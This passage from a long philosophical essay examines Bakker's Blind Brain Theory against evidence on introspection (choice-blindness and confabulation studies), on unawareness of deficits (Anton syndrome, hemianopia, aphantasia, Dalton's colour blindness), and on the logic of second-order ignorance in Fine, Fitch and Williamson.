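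Philosophers then use the same shortcuts to ask what the mind is. Nothing warns them of a mistake, so the result feels like an answer, and they build theories on it. Dretske, for example, observed that when you attend to an experience, you find only the thing experienced. Philosophers call this transparency, and some treat it as a remarkable property of consciousness that brain science will struggle to explain. Bakker suspects that it is just what we should expect if no information about the steps between the object and the experience ever reaches awareness.

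Bakker's clearest case is free will, which he discusses in *Enlightenment How?* (2018). When you decide to get up and make tea, you notice the decision but very little of what led to it, so the decision seems to begin with you. Bakker thinks we conclude that the decision had no cause because we notice none, just as Aristotle concluded that there was no parallax because none was visible.

This is a good argument against anyone who believes in free will because decisions feel uncaused, but not against philosophers who think a free decision is one that follows from a person's own reasons, because they never claimed that it had no causes.

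In *Crash Space*, Bakker (2017) uses the title phrase for situations where our mental tools seem to fit a problem but cannot solve it. He thinks causal information about people puts us in such situations. A teacher who calls a pupil lazy, for example, is using a shortcut that worked when nobody knew anything about learning disabilities. In criminal courts, evidence of a brain abnormality tends to make an offender seem less responsible, which lightens the sentence. But it may also predict that he will offend again. In one study Bakker cites, inmates with low activity in the brain's anterior cingulate were about twice as likely to reoffend. A parole board could therefore keep him in prison longer because of the same abnormality that made him seem less to blame.

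Bakker attributes the discomfort to shortcuts that evolved without such information. A simpler explanation is that blame and danger are separate questions. We quarantine people with infectious diseases without blaming them, and although this can be unpleasant, nobody finds it paradoxical.

### Stockings, detergent and a job application

Bakker's claim that we have poor access to the causes of what we do is easier to test than his claims about philosophy. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They influenced people's behaviour, asked them to explain it, and compared the explanations with the actual influence.

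In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

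In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first detergent that came to mind. Some had memorised "ocean–moon", which Nisbett and Wilson hoped would prompt the brand name Tide. Across this and similar items, the word pairs doubled the rate of intended answers from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent" or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably influenced them.

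Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour by consulting a common-sense theory of what usually makes someone act that way. If so, a bystander could explain it equally well. Nisbett and Bellows (1977) tested this with students who read a file on a woman applying to work at a crisis centre. The file varied in several details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The students then judged her and said how much each detail had influenced them. Their answers about these influences were mostly wrong, except when they judged her intelligence. The answers also closely resembled the guesses of other students, who had not read the file, about what a reader would say.

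Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticized these studies in 1978, pointing out that an effect found by comparing groups may be impossible for any one person to report. Suppose a student in the detergent study says that she named Tide because her mother used it. Some students named Tide without the cue, and she may be someone who would have named it anyway. In that case she is right about herself, even though the cue affected the group.

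Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) raised another difficulty about the stockings. Shoppers probably looked at them from left to right, and may have preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. If so, a shopper who said the last pair seemed to have the best knit could be describing her actual comparison. Position would have affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked. She would still be wrong to deny that position mattered, but she would be mistaken about a more remote cause.

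Nisbett and Wilson also claimed less than people sometimes attribute to them, since they accepted that we know a great deal about our current sensations, plans and focus of attention. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to while they do a task. If you multiply 24 by 36 in your head while talking aloud, you will probably say "720" and "144" on the way to 864, and a listener can check that these steps would produce the answer. But you can't report how 144 came to mind.

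### The wrong photograph

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues devised a more striking test in 2005 that avoids the problem of comparing groups. An experimenter showed the participant photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter put both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained their choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

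Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. Johansson and colleagues then added every case where someone later claimed to have suspected something, which brought the total to no more than 26%. Participants noticed more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but how alike the two women looked made no clear difference.

People who missed a swap went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the wrong face had. Johansson and colleagues rated how emotional, detailed and certain these explanations were, and could not tell them apart from explanations of real choices.

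After the experiment, the researchers described an imaginary study in which faces were swapped and asked participants whether they would notice. Of those who had noticed nothing in the real experiment, 84% said they would. They had missed the swaps and also did not know that they would miss such swaps. Bakker's argument relies on this second mistake.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues have also found the effect in experiments that did not use photographs. In 2010 they had 180 supermarket customers compare jams and teas, then secretly switched the samples. Customers detected no more than a third of the switches, and not much more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In 2012 they reversed some of people's answers on a survey of moral opinions, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements.

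A participant who praises earrings that the woman he chose did not have cannot be reporting what made him choose her. He has invented a reason without noticing. But photographs in ordinary life do not change while they lie on a table, so it may be perfectly sensible for him to trust the card in his hand over his memory of a face he saw for a few seconds. The experiment shows that people can make up a reason and feel as though they remember it, but not that they do so when nobody has switched the cards. Even so, the explanations people give with and without a switch look uncomfortably similar.

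Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but before some of the participants saw the photograph again, a trained interviewer guided them through a careful description of how they had made the choice. These participants detected the swap in 80% of cases, while participants without this help missed it in about 80%. Petitmengin concludes that people can gain access to their decisions with the right kind of effort. But the interview may simply have fixed the chosen face in their memory, since anyone who remembers the face will spot the wrong one without knowing why they liked it. Either way, participants did much better by drawing on something they already had, without the interviewer telling them what to look for.

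The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Bakker's. People are often wrong about what caused their choices, and they usually can't tell a wrong explanation from a right one. They are much better at reporting what they are thinking about, and the right help can make them harder to fool. None of these experiments tests whether philosophers' puzzles about consciousness come from missing information.

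### Using the concepts one discredits

Many philosophers think that Bakker's theory defeats itself. He holds that meaning, purpose and truth, as they appear to us when we reflect, arise because the brain can tell so little about its own activity. But a theory has to mean something, and Bakker presumably wants his to be true. *Unnecessary Mechanism* (2013), a critical reply to him, opens with a joke by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead about scientists whose purpose is to prove that they have no purposes.

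The charge of self-refutation is older than Bakker, because it applies to anyone who wants to abandon our everyday picture of the mind. Paul Churchland answered it in 1981 with a parody in which a defender of vital spirit, the substance once thought to make things alive, argues that anyone who denies vital spirit must be dead, so the denial is just noise. This argument fails because it assumes that only vital spirit could make a person alive. Churchland thinks the charge of self-refutation likewise assumes that only beliefs and meanings, as we now conceive of them, could make a sentence worth asserting.

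The parody works better now that biology has explained life without vital spirit. Nobody has yet explained assertion or truth without meaning.

Bakker can answer differently, because he doesn't think people should stop using these concepts. Children use "about" and "for" correctly without any theory of what the words refer to, and as a boy he could say what a frog's eyes were for and use that to catch frogs. He objects only to treating our reflections on such words as insight into nature. So he can use "about" as he would use "sunrise", without accepting the theory the word suggests. This seems to me enough to answer the charge of contradiction, but he still needs a way to restate sentences about truth, as an astronomer can restate any sentence about the sunrise in terms of the earth's rotation. He accepts that getting rid of meaning would explain nothing by itself.

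Bakker also differs from some of his predecessors about why the everyday picture of the mind is so hard to give up. Wilfrid Sellars, according to *Eliminative Materialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia, suggested that it might be a theory we inherit from our culture, which could in principle be false. People can abandon a theory, but Bakker thinks our intuitions about minds are more like a Necker cube, the line drawing that keeps flipping between two orientations however well you understand it.

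Ben Cain, a writer who debated Bakker online, accepts most of Bakker's scientific claims. In *Mechanists and Transcendentalists, Kant we all just get along?* (2013), he agrees that we are not what we intuitively take ourselves to be, but he thinks this matters most to people who already assume science is the only kind of knowledge. An account of how we appear to ourselves could still be worth having, even if that appearance is inaccurate.

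### Seeing it from outside

Bakker holds that nothing marks the limits of our self-knowledge, and he credits science with finding them. He claims that we cannot detect the neglect by reflecting, which still allows other people to measure it. Johansson's participants could not tell that they were explaining the wrong choice, but the experimenter could, because she had kept the other photograph. Complexity is also less of an obstacle from outside. Thousands of engineers with drawings and computers can build an airliner, even though none of them could keep every part in her head.

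Scientists have the same kind of brain as everyone else. They do better because they write things down, use instruments and correct each other, so no single person's sense of having understood has to be reliable. This defends the experiments, but it is a weaker defence of the Blind Brain Theory, which is largely Bakker's own reflection on other people's experiments. Bakker asks a philosopher he is criticising why, if human thinking is such a patchwork, the philosopher assumes that philosophical reflection is any cleaner, and the same question applies to Bakker's theory.

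The theory may also explain too much. If philosophers disagree about the mind, Bakker can say that they have taken their shortcuts too far. If they agree, he can say that they share the same blindness, and if they reject his theory, he can say that this blindness is the reason. He remarks that being blind to our own blindness "would explain the last twenty-five centuries, at least". But a problem can go unsolved for other reasons. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, for reasons unrelated to their ability to introspect.

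The theory would be easier to trust if Bakker used it to predict where introspection should succeed. He thinks our shortcuts fit the problems that mattered to our ancestors, so people should be good at judging whether they are about to remember a name and bad at judging how they chose between two jobs. If psychologists found that people were just as accurate about things no ancestor had any use for, that would count against the theory.

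In a 1989 paper, McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. Species may differ in what they are closed to, so we may be able to grasp things that a monkey or a rat can't. He argues that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that we are closed to it. We can study consciousness by introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, or we can look at a brain, which shows us only tissue. The concepts we form in either way apply only to what we observe that way, so neither leads us to the property that connects the brain to consciousness.

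Bakker agrees with McGinn that unaided reflection will not solve the problem, but he sees no reason to think it will stay closed to us. He expects research on the brain to explain why we say we are conscious and why consciousness strikes us as mysterious. McGinn could reply that even a complete account of how the brain produces every remark about consciousness would explain only what we say, and would not reach the part that is closed to us. Bakker would answer that such an account would leave nothing out, because it was introspection that led us to expect a further mystery.

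## What do people who do not notice a lost or missing ability show?

Bakker likens our ignorance of our own minds to anosognosia, a patient's unawareness of their own deficit. Anosognosia is much easier to check than what introspection leaves out, which is hard to establish. An examiner can test whether a patient can tell a watch from a pair of scissors, then ask him how well he sees.

### Going blind without noticing

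People with Anton syndrome have gone completely blind and do not know it. Usually their eyes still work, but a stroke has damaged both occipital lobes, the parts of the brain that process signals from the eyes. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces the first description to the Roman philosopher Seneca. He described a woman named Harpaste who suddenly lost her sight and kept asking her attendant to move her to other rooms, saying hers were too dark.

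Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, describe a man of 61 who came to hospital with a headache and vomiting. He had bled into the back of his brain on the right and already had damage on the left. He could recognise objects by touch but not by sight, and he did not blink when something came at his eyes. On the fifth day, after surgery, he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and he said he could see. When someone showed him scissors, he reported a white coat, which is a reasonable guess in a hospital. Another time he misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted he had been right.

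About a month after his admission, he could recognise objects held close to his face, and he acknowledged that his vision was poor. Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out delirium, so confusion may have caused some of his answers.

Not every patient invents things to see. Michel and colleagues mention one who admitted he couldn't tell how many fingers his doctor was holding up. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he raised his voice and repeated the claim. He knew he had failed the test but still did not conclude that he was blind.

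Other patients notice that something is wrong but blame their surroundings. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman with mild dementia who walked into objects but denied any trouble with her sight. When asked about a doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. But she felt for the cutlery on her tray and accepted help with her meals. Towards the end of her stay, she asked a nurse to light some candles because the room seemed dark. Like Harpaste, she attributed the problem to the room instead of her sight.

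### How many people fail to notice

Nobody has a good estimate of how common Anton syndrome is, but people often fail to notice smaller losses. A stroke on one side of the brain can cause hemianopia, the loss of half of the visual field. The person may, for example, see nothing to the left of where he is looking. In the studies that Michel and colleagues collected, the proportion of patients unaware of their hemianopia ranged from 19% to 88%.

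The rates differ partly because researchers asked at different times. The study that found 19% tested people within a week of their stroke, while one that found 62% tested them within a day. Patients learn a good deal in the first week by walking into door frames and talking to doctors. The effect of time is clearer when researchers follow the same people. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes a study that followed 58 stroke patients. The rate of unawareness of paralysis fell from over 30% after three days to 18% after a week and 5% after six months.

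Researchers also disagree about what counts as unaware. Suppose 100 people have hemianopia. Forty mention it without prompting, another 30 admit it when a doctor asks about their sight, 20 more accept it after a test, and 10 never do. A study could truthfully report that 60%, 30% or 10% were unaware, depending on what it counted as awareness. For paralysis, Besharati and colleagues found published rates of unawareness from 1% to 77%. One team found only 10% to 18% when it did not count patients as unaware if they acknowledged their weakness before anyone demonstrated it.

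Some studies count how many patients complain of a loss, which is not the same as how many notice it. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, cites a cohort of 479 patients in which 16% did not complain specifically of losing part of their visual field. A patient may know about a loss and not complain of it, or may complain of blurred vision without realising that half of the visual field is missing.

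Confusion after a stroke is unlikely to explain the high figures, because the study that found 62% excluded people with dementia or schizophrenia. People without brain damage can also miss large gaps in their vision. Michel and colleagues cite a study of 153 people with macular degeneration, a retinal disease that destroys the centre of vision. Of these, 56% did not know they had blind areas that remained with both eyes open, though some of these areas were 30 degrees across, roughly the size of a hand at arm's length.

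Other studies of macular degeneration reported unawareness rates of 84% and 98%, but they probably counted people who did not know they had the disease. The same problem affects the common estimate that only half of people with open-angle glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, know they have it. Someone in the early stages may have very little loss to notice. The 56% figure is more informative because it concerns blind areas the researchers had measured.

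### Expecting, comparing and judging

You notice that a clock has stopped because you expect a tick, hear silence, and conclude that the clock needs winding. Michel and colleagues think that people notice a loss of sight in much the same way:

1. They form an expectation of what normal vision would give them.
2. They compare it with the signals they are receiving.
3. They judge what any mismatch means for how well they can see.

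If any of these steps fails, people go on believing that their sight is fine. Michel and colleagues summarize this as "no news is good news". Bakker attributes the same default to animals in general, and in this case there is clinical evidence for it.

A patient may be unable to form the expectation because the damaged part of the brain is also the part he would use to picture normal sight. If a doctor asked whether anything had changed, the patient would try to recall how a room used to look, and the remembered room would lack the same half as the real one. Loss of colour vision may work like this too. Michel and colleagues describe a man who called every coloured object greyish. When doctors confronted him with the loss, he was astonished and blamed the lighting. They asked if he had found it hard to eat colourless food, and he said no, because "Spinach, for example, is just green." He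 still knew facts about colour but apparently did not use them to check what he was seeing.

When a disease reduces sight slowly, people's expectation of what they should see can fade too. Glaucoma develops over 10 to 15 years and usually begins at the edges of vision. Vision changes little from month to month, so people have no recent memory of much better sight to compare it with. Some even say they see better than they did before the disease.

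The comparison can fail if the brain supplies something in place of the missing signal. A doctor held a comb in front of a blind man, who described a small exercise book. When asked if the image might come from his memory, the man replied that he did see an exercise book. Michel and colleagues suggest that such patients have vivid mental images and can no longer tell them from sight. *Facial blindsight* describes another blind man with Anton syndrome, who heard someone nearby and said the person was wearing red clothes and a green hat.

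Judgment is the hardest step to isolate. In a few people with Anton syndrome, the damage lies between the eyes and the visual cortex, so the cortex might still be able to produce expectations. These people also tend to have damage to frontal brain areas that help us monitor ourselves, but Michel and colleagues admit that their cases are difficult to interpret. There is also some evidence from hemianopia, where patients who are unaware of their loss are more overconfident about their answers to riddles than patients who are aware of it. This overconfidence may have existed before the stroke or resulted from it.

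### Why awareness comes back with sight

Several patients, including the man who had lost his colour vision, realised what had happened to them only as their sight began to return. Michel and colleagues can explain this. If the same part of the brain supplies both sight and the expectation of it, the two should recover together, and the patient can then compare the poor picture he has with the good one he expects. So people should find partial losses easier to notice than complete ones, even though one might expect total blindness to be the easiest to notice.

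The evidence for this comes from a handful of case reports, and other things change while sight returns. Swelling goes down, attention improves, and people have been telling the patient for weeks that he cannot see. The man who mistook scissors for a white coat admitted his poor vision late in his hospital stay, by which time any of these changes could have been the reason.

Hemianopia also looks like a counterexample, because it is a partial loss and patients very often don't notice it. Michel and colleagues could reply that the loss is complete within the missing half, so the patient has nothing left there to compare. This is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since most losses are partial in one sense and complete in another. Testing patients' imagination directly would be better. If the account is right, people who don't notice that they have lost colour should also be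 unable to picture it, and they should regain that ability by the time they become aware of the loss.

### Other explanations

Mistaking mental images for sight may be enough to explain the man with the exercise book, but it doesn't seem to explain every case of unnoticed sight loss. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost much or all of their sight, have elaborate visual hallucinations but still know about their loss. Many people with anosognosia don't describe anything imaginary in the area they cannot see, and there is no evidence that anyone's brain fills in an entire visual field.

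Inattention is a better candidate. After a stroke on the right side of the brain, people often ignore whatever is on their left. Neurologists call this neglect, in a different sense from Bakker's. A patient who ignores what is on his left might also fail to notice that he can't see it. In *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"*, Carota, Bianchini and colleagues (2013) studied a 69-year-old patient who had lost the upper part of his visual field and vigorously denied it. Objects there could still speed up his responses to things he saw lower down, and he was inattentive to his left. They suggest that people may deny blindness only if they have both this remaining unconscious sight and damage to the right side of the brain.

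Inattention to one side cannot explain every case, however. Some people with hemianopia attend normally to the affected side and still don't know that they cannot see there. Others turn their heads towards that side more often than they used to. Inattention to one side also cannot explain why someone would fail to notice a loss of colour or a hole in the middle of their vision.

Poor memory does not explain every case of unnoticed vision loss. A patient with a poor memory might forget each failed test and go on believing that he sees well. But patients with Anton syndrome who learn that they are blind generally remember it, and many people with hemianopia or eye disease have normal memory.

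The oldest rival explanation is denial, meaning that patients find the truth too painful to accept. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how Weinstein and Kahn tested this by asking relatives what the patients had been like before they fell ill. Patients who were unaware of their paralysis had used denial to cope more often than those who were aware. But what the relatives had just seen may have influenced their answers. Denial is also a poor explanation for unawareness of hemianopia, because patients often accept the loss as soon as a doctor demonstrates it.

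People also do not always deny the worst news. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* cites a study of 57 people with strokes on the right side of the brain. Ten knew that one side of their body was weak but did not know that they were ignoring things on their left, while two showed the reverse. If they were protecting themselves from distress, one would expect more of them to deny the weakness. The result also counts against a general loss of insight, since a person could be aware of one deficit but not another.

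Michel and colleagues' account does fairly well in this comparison, partly because it can include false images and poor memory as ways a step can fail. Denial may still contribute in some people, especially those with paralysis.

### How patients find out

People with hemianopia usually find out about it by failing at something they expected to do. In perimetry, the patient stares at a central point and presses a button whenever a small light appears elsewhere. The machine records which lights he misses, and a doctor can show him that they were all on one side. This often persuades him, but some patients stay unaware for months despite being shown.

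A patient could in principle reach the same conclusion at home, from the bruises on his left arm. But people adapt without thinking about it. A patient who turns his head more often sees more of the room, so he has fewer surprises to learn from. If he notices that he now turns his head all the time, though, he may start to wonder why.

In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and three colleagues worked with LM, a 76-year-old woman whose left side was completely paralysed after a stroke. She claimed that she could walk and clap her hands, and she falsely remembered washing and dressing herself without help. Patients like her typically remain unaware of their paralysis even when someone moves the paralysed arm into view. The researchers filmed LM answering questions about her paralysis and played her 90 seconds of the recording. She immediately said that she had not been very realistic. Four weeks later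 she was still aware of her paralysis, and her depression score had risen above average.

Fotopoulou and colleagues suggest two reasons why the film worked when the sight of LM's own arm would not have. She saw herself from outside, as she would see another person. She also was not trying to move at the time, so she could not mistake an intention to move for actual movement. Both were true of the single viewing, so it cannot show whether one or both mattered.

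Researchers then tried video with other patients. *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2014) reports on two people, one soon after the stroke and the other at a later stage. Both immediately became more aware, but this did not automatically make them aware of everything they could no longer do. For example, a patient had to learn about an arm and a leg separately. Allum, Whittaker and Green (2025), in *Knowing and not knowing*, describe a man in his fifties who responded as dramatically as LM and later became unaware again.

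That makes four patients in all. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found only nine treatment studies, covering 24 cases. In one, four people with long-standing paralysis attempted actions, failed, and reviewed their errors, which improved their awareness. Kim and colleagues consider video and training on errors promising, but no randomised trial has tested either. Most people eventually recover awareness without treatment, which cannot easily explain why LM changed her mind within minutes but could explain why she was still aware a month later.

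It is also unclear how much it matters that patients see themselves. Besharati and colleagues describe an experiment in which 21 people with schizophrenia watched a film of themselves and 19 others watched an actor with the same symptoms. Both groups gained insight into their illness, with no clear difference between them. Schizophrenia is very different from paralysis, but the same comparison is worth trying with stroke patients.

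### Never having had it

All of these people had lost an ability. A person who has lacked an ability since birth has no earlier experience to compare with the present, so the process that Michel and colleagues describe can't begin. Similarly, someone who has only owned silent clocks doesn't notice the absence of ticking.

The English chemist John Dalton discovered in his twenties that he was colour-blind. In 1792 he noticed that a pink geranium, which looked sky-blue to him by day, looked red by candlelight. He assumed that it would change for everyone and asked his friends to look. They saw no great difference, and only his brother agreed with him. He had already met plenty of evidence, since people had thought he was joking when he sometimes asked them in earnest whether a flower was blue or pink.

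Dalton noticed something about the flower by candlelight, and his friends told him that the peculiarity was in his own sight. He wrongly believed that the fluid in his eyes was blue and absorbed red light, and he asked for someone to examine his eyes after his death. His doctor found the fluid clear. In 1995 researchers extracted DNA from what remained of one eye and concluded that he had lacked the pigment most sensitive to the middle of the visible spectrum.

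Some people also go for years without realising that others can form mental images. When Francis Galton asked scientists in 1880 to picture their breakfast table, many protested that they did not know what he meant and took "mental imagery" for a figure of speech. Later researchers have doubted that imagery was as rare among scientists as Galton thought, but some people do misunderstand the term in this way. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and two colleagues gave the name "aphantasia" to the lifelong absence of imagery and described 21 people who had it. These people had typically learned in their teens or twenties, from conversation or reading, that when others spoke of seeing things in the mind's eye, they meant an experience rather like seeing.

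Pupil measurements suggest that people with aphantasia differ from others in what they experience, not just in how cautiously they describe it. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright, as they do in real light. In a 2022 experiment by Lachlan Kay and colleagues, people with aphantasia showed the normal pupil response to real light but no sign of it when they tried to imagine light. For years, many of them had no reason to suspect that they differed from other people.

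Zeman had earlier studied a man, MX, who suddenly lost the ability to form mental images at 65, after a heart procedure. MX noticed the change himself. The contrast with the 21 people suggests that having an earlier experience to compare with helps a great deal in noticing the lack, though one man is not much evidence.

MX's case is also a problem for Michel and colleagues' view that people fail to notice a loss of sight because they can no longer picture what sight was like. MX lost his ability to picture things and still noticed that it was gone. The difference may be that people try to form images and notice when they fail, just as someone who tries to whistle notices when no sound comes out. Seeing takes no such effort, so people have no failed attempt to notice until somebody tests their sight.

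### How good is Bakker's comparison?

Cases of anosognosia support one of Bakker's claims, that people can lack a great deal of information without feeling that anything is missing. They may also produce confident answers in place of the missing information. People with macular degeneration are better evidence for this than people with Anton syndrome, because Bakker's claim is about healthy brains and macular degeneration damages the retina rather than the brain.

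The comparison with Bakker's agents fails because these patients have the concept of the ability they lost. The man who called a pair of scissors a white coat had been able to see for about 60 years. He understood the question "Can you see?" and gave the wrong answer, much as the physicist of 1910 had a wrong theory of gamma rays. LM needed only 90 seconds of film to recognise her paralysis because she already knew what it was to move an arm. Bakker's agents are more like the Alexandrian, who lacked the concepts needed to ask his question.

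Dalton and the people with aphantasia are closer to what Bakker has in mind, since they had never had the ability and did not suspect that it was missing. Even they had learned the words "red" and "picture" from other people, and used them in their own way. Once they took the difference seriously, they could learn that something was missing and roughly where, though no description could give them the experience.

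These people learned what they lacked from others who had it. But medial neglect is supposed to affect every human being, so there is nobody with better introspection to ask. We would need an independent record to check our introspection against, as in perimetry, where the machine records where each light appeared. In Johansson's experiment, the photograph that the experimenter kept back was such a record. For the larger questions about consciousness, philosophers do not agree on what introspection would be missing.

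## Can an agent know that it is ignorant of its own ignorance?

LM learned from a film that she was paralysed, and Dalton learned from his friends that he was colour-blind. Logic can partly answer whether either of them could have found out just by thinking carefully about what they knew, because some statements about a person's ignorance can be true but impossible for that person to know.

### Fine's theorem

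Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p", where p can be any statement, such as "the museum is open today". An agent is ignorant whether p if she knows neither p nor its opposite:

Ip = not-Kp and not-K(not-p)

A tourist who hasn't looked up the opening hours is ignorant in this sense. She also knows that she is, so K(Ip) is true of her as well. An agent is second-order ignorant whether p if she doesn't know whether she is ignorant whether p:

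IIp = not-K(Ip) and not-K(not-Ip)

For example, let p be Bragg's theory of gamma rays, which the physicist of 1910 believes. He doesn't know p, because it is false, and he doesn't know not-p, because he believes p. He doesn't know that he is ignorant, because he thinks he has the answer. He also doesn't know that he is *not* ignorant, because he is, and nobody can know something false.

The philosopher Kit Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, proved that nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant about a particular question. He makes three assumptions:

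- Whatever an agent knows is true.
- An agent knows everything that follows logically from what she knows.
- If an agent knows something, she knows that she knows it.

The proof can be put in three steps:

1. IIp implies Ip. Suppose that she is not ignorant whether p. Then she knows p or she knows not-p. By the third assumption she knows that she knows it, so she knows that she is not ignorant, which is K(not-Ip). But IIp requires that she not know this. So if IIp is true, Ip must be true too.
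2. Now suppose that she knows IIp. Since Ip follows from IIp, she also knows Ip. That gives us K(Ip).
3. Whatever she knows is true, so IIp is true. But the first half of IIp is not-K(Ip), which contradicts step 2.

To know that he was second-order ignorant about gamma rays, the physicist would have to know that he was ignorant about them. But then he would no longer be second-order ignorant.

Fine shows that a person can't always discover his ignorance by listing everything he knows and checking whether the answer is on the list, because someone who is second-order ignorant could write a correct list without being able to know that it was complete. If the physicist's list had no answer about gamma rays, he would think it was too short because it left out Bragg's theory.

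Fine also shows that second-order ignorance implies ignorance of every higher order. A second-order ignorant person doesn't know whether he is second-order ignorant, doesn't know whether he is ignorant of that, and so on. So for any question, a person either knows the answer, knows that he is ignorant of it, or is ignorant at every order. Fine compares the last of these to "a black hole from which there is no epistemic escape".

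The theorem rules out an agent knowing that it is ignorant of its own ignorance while it is in that state. It does not rule out leaving the state, or knowing afterwards that one had been in it. LM, for example, was ignorant at every level only until she watched the film.

### "It is raining and nobody knows it"

Fine's theorem is related to a result that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. The statement "It is raining and nobody knows that it is raining" is probably true of some empty stretch of ocean right now. But nobody could know it, because anyone who did would know that it was raining, which would make the second half false. Thomas Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, recounts that Fitch credited the idea to an anonymous referee. Joe Salerno later found in the archives that the referee was Alonzo Church, a founder of computer science.

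Fitch's argument relies only on two assumptions: that whatever we know is true, and that anyone who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q. Knowing something need not imply knowing that one knows it.

Given all three of his assumptions, Fine shows that second-order ignorance is equivalent to being ignorant whether p and not knowing that one is. He names this state after Rumsfeld. It has the form of Fitch's example, with "I am ignorant whether p" replacing "it is raining". Fine also proves that if a claim is only about what an agent knows concerning p, and she cannot know the claim, then it implies that she is second-order ignorant whether p.

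Fitch's result still allows people to know that there are truths nobody knows. The number of *T. rex* that ever lived was odd or even, and nobody knows which. So one of these two statements is true:

- The number was odd, and nobody knows that it was odd.
- The number was even, and nobody knows that it was even.

No one could know either statement, yet we know that one of them is true. Raleigh makes the general point that we can know that some truth is unknown to us, but we can't know this of any particular truth.

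Raleigh thinks that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher contradicted himself on this point. Rescher argued that nobody can ever identify a scientific question that will stay unanswered forever, because we cannot imagine the concepts that future scientists will use. But he then gave the question of whether any such questions exist as an example of one that science could never settle. If he knew that science would never settle it, he had done what he said nobody could do. Raleigh concludes that the question of whether we can identify such a case may well stay open forever, but that we can't know that it will.

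### Knowing that there is one somewhere

Fine extended his theorem to show that an agent cannot know that she is second-order ignorant about at least one question on a finite list, even if she doesn't know which one. The analogy with *T. rex* might have led us to expect that she could.

Suppose Ann knows she is second-order ignorant about at least one of two questions, whether p and whether q, and that she is in fact second-order ignorant about whether p. Because she doesn't know that she is ignorant whether p, it is possible, for all she knows, that she knows whether p. If she did, then by the third assumption she would know that she did, and she would still know that she was second-order ignorant about at least one of the two questions. So she could work out that she was second-order ignorant about whether q. But nobody can know this about a particular question, so Ann can't know what we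 supposed she knew. With a longer list, we can use the same argument to eliminate one question at a time until only one is left.

If the list never ends, there is no last question, and the argument fails. Ann might, for example, face an endless series of situations numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where in each one she can rule out all the earlier situations but none of the later ones. In situation 5 she doesn't know whether she is past situation 5. But for all she knows she is in situation 6, where she would know that she was past 5. So in situation 5 she is second-order ignorant about whether she is past 5, and the same is true of every other situation and its number. Since she is second-order ignorant about something in every situation, she can know that she is, even though all three of Fine's assumptions hold.

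This helps agents with infinitely many questions, but people usually worry about finite lists. The proofreader, for instance, may be confident about each of the 400 corrections she has made to a book, although in every previous book at least one of her corrections turned out to be wrong. A wrong correction she is confident about is a case of second-order ignorance, so Fine's extended theorem implies that she cannot know she has made one in this book.

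That is hard to believe. A defender of Fine's assumptions could reply that the proofreader doesn't know it and only has very strong evidence. Similarly, people often say that if you hold one lottery ticket in a million, you can be almost certain that it will lose, but you don't *know* that it will. This reply is fair, and in practice the proofreader doesn't need to know, since she can have the book checked again either way. But the example could also be a reason to doubt the assumptions.

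### Do we know that we know?

The third assumption, that knowing implies knowing that one knows, is the most open to doubt. Fine himself calls it "somewhat controversial". In the best-known argument against it, from *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson imagines a man trying to judge the height of a distant tree by eye.

Suppose the tree is 600 inches tall. The man can't judge heights to the nearest inch, so whatever height the tree is, he doesn't know that it isn't one inch shorter. He knows he has this limitation. He also knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, since he can see it. By the third assumption, he knows that he knows this. But he knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it wasn't 0. So he can conclude that the tree isn't 1 inch tall. By the same reasoning it isn't 2 inches tall, or 3, and after 600 steps he has concluded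 that it isn't 600 inches tall, which is false.

Williamson rejects the third assumption. On his view, knowledge needs a margin for error, and knowing that you know needs a wider one. The man may know that the tree isn't 300 inches tall while being too close to the limit of his eyesight to know that he knows it. Others would reject a different assumption, such as that the man knows the limits of his own eyesight precisely enough to rely on them at every height, or that he could make 600 inferences in a row without losing his knowledge along the way. I find Williamson's diagnosis more natural, because people seem to know things without knowing that they know them.

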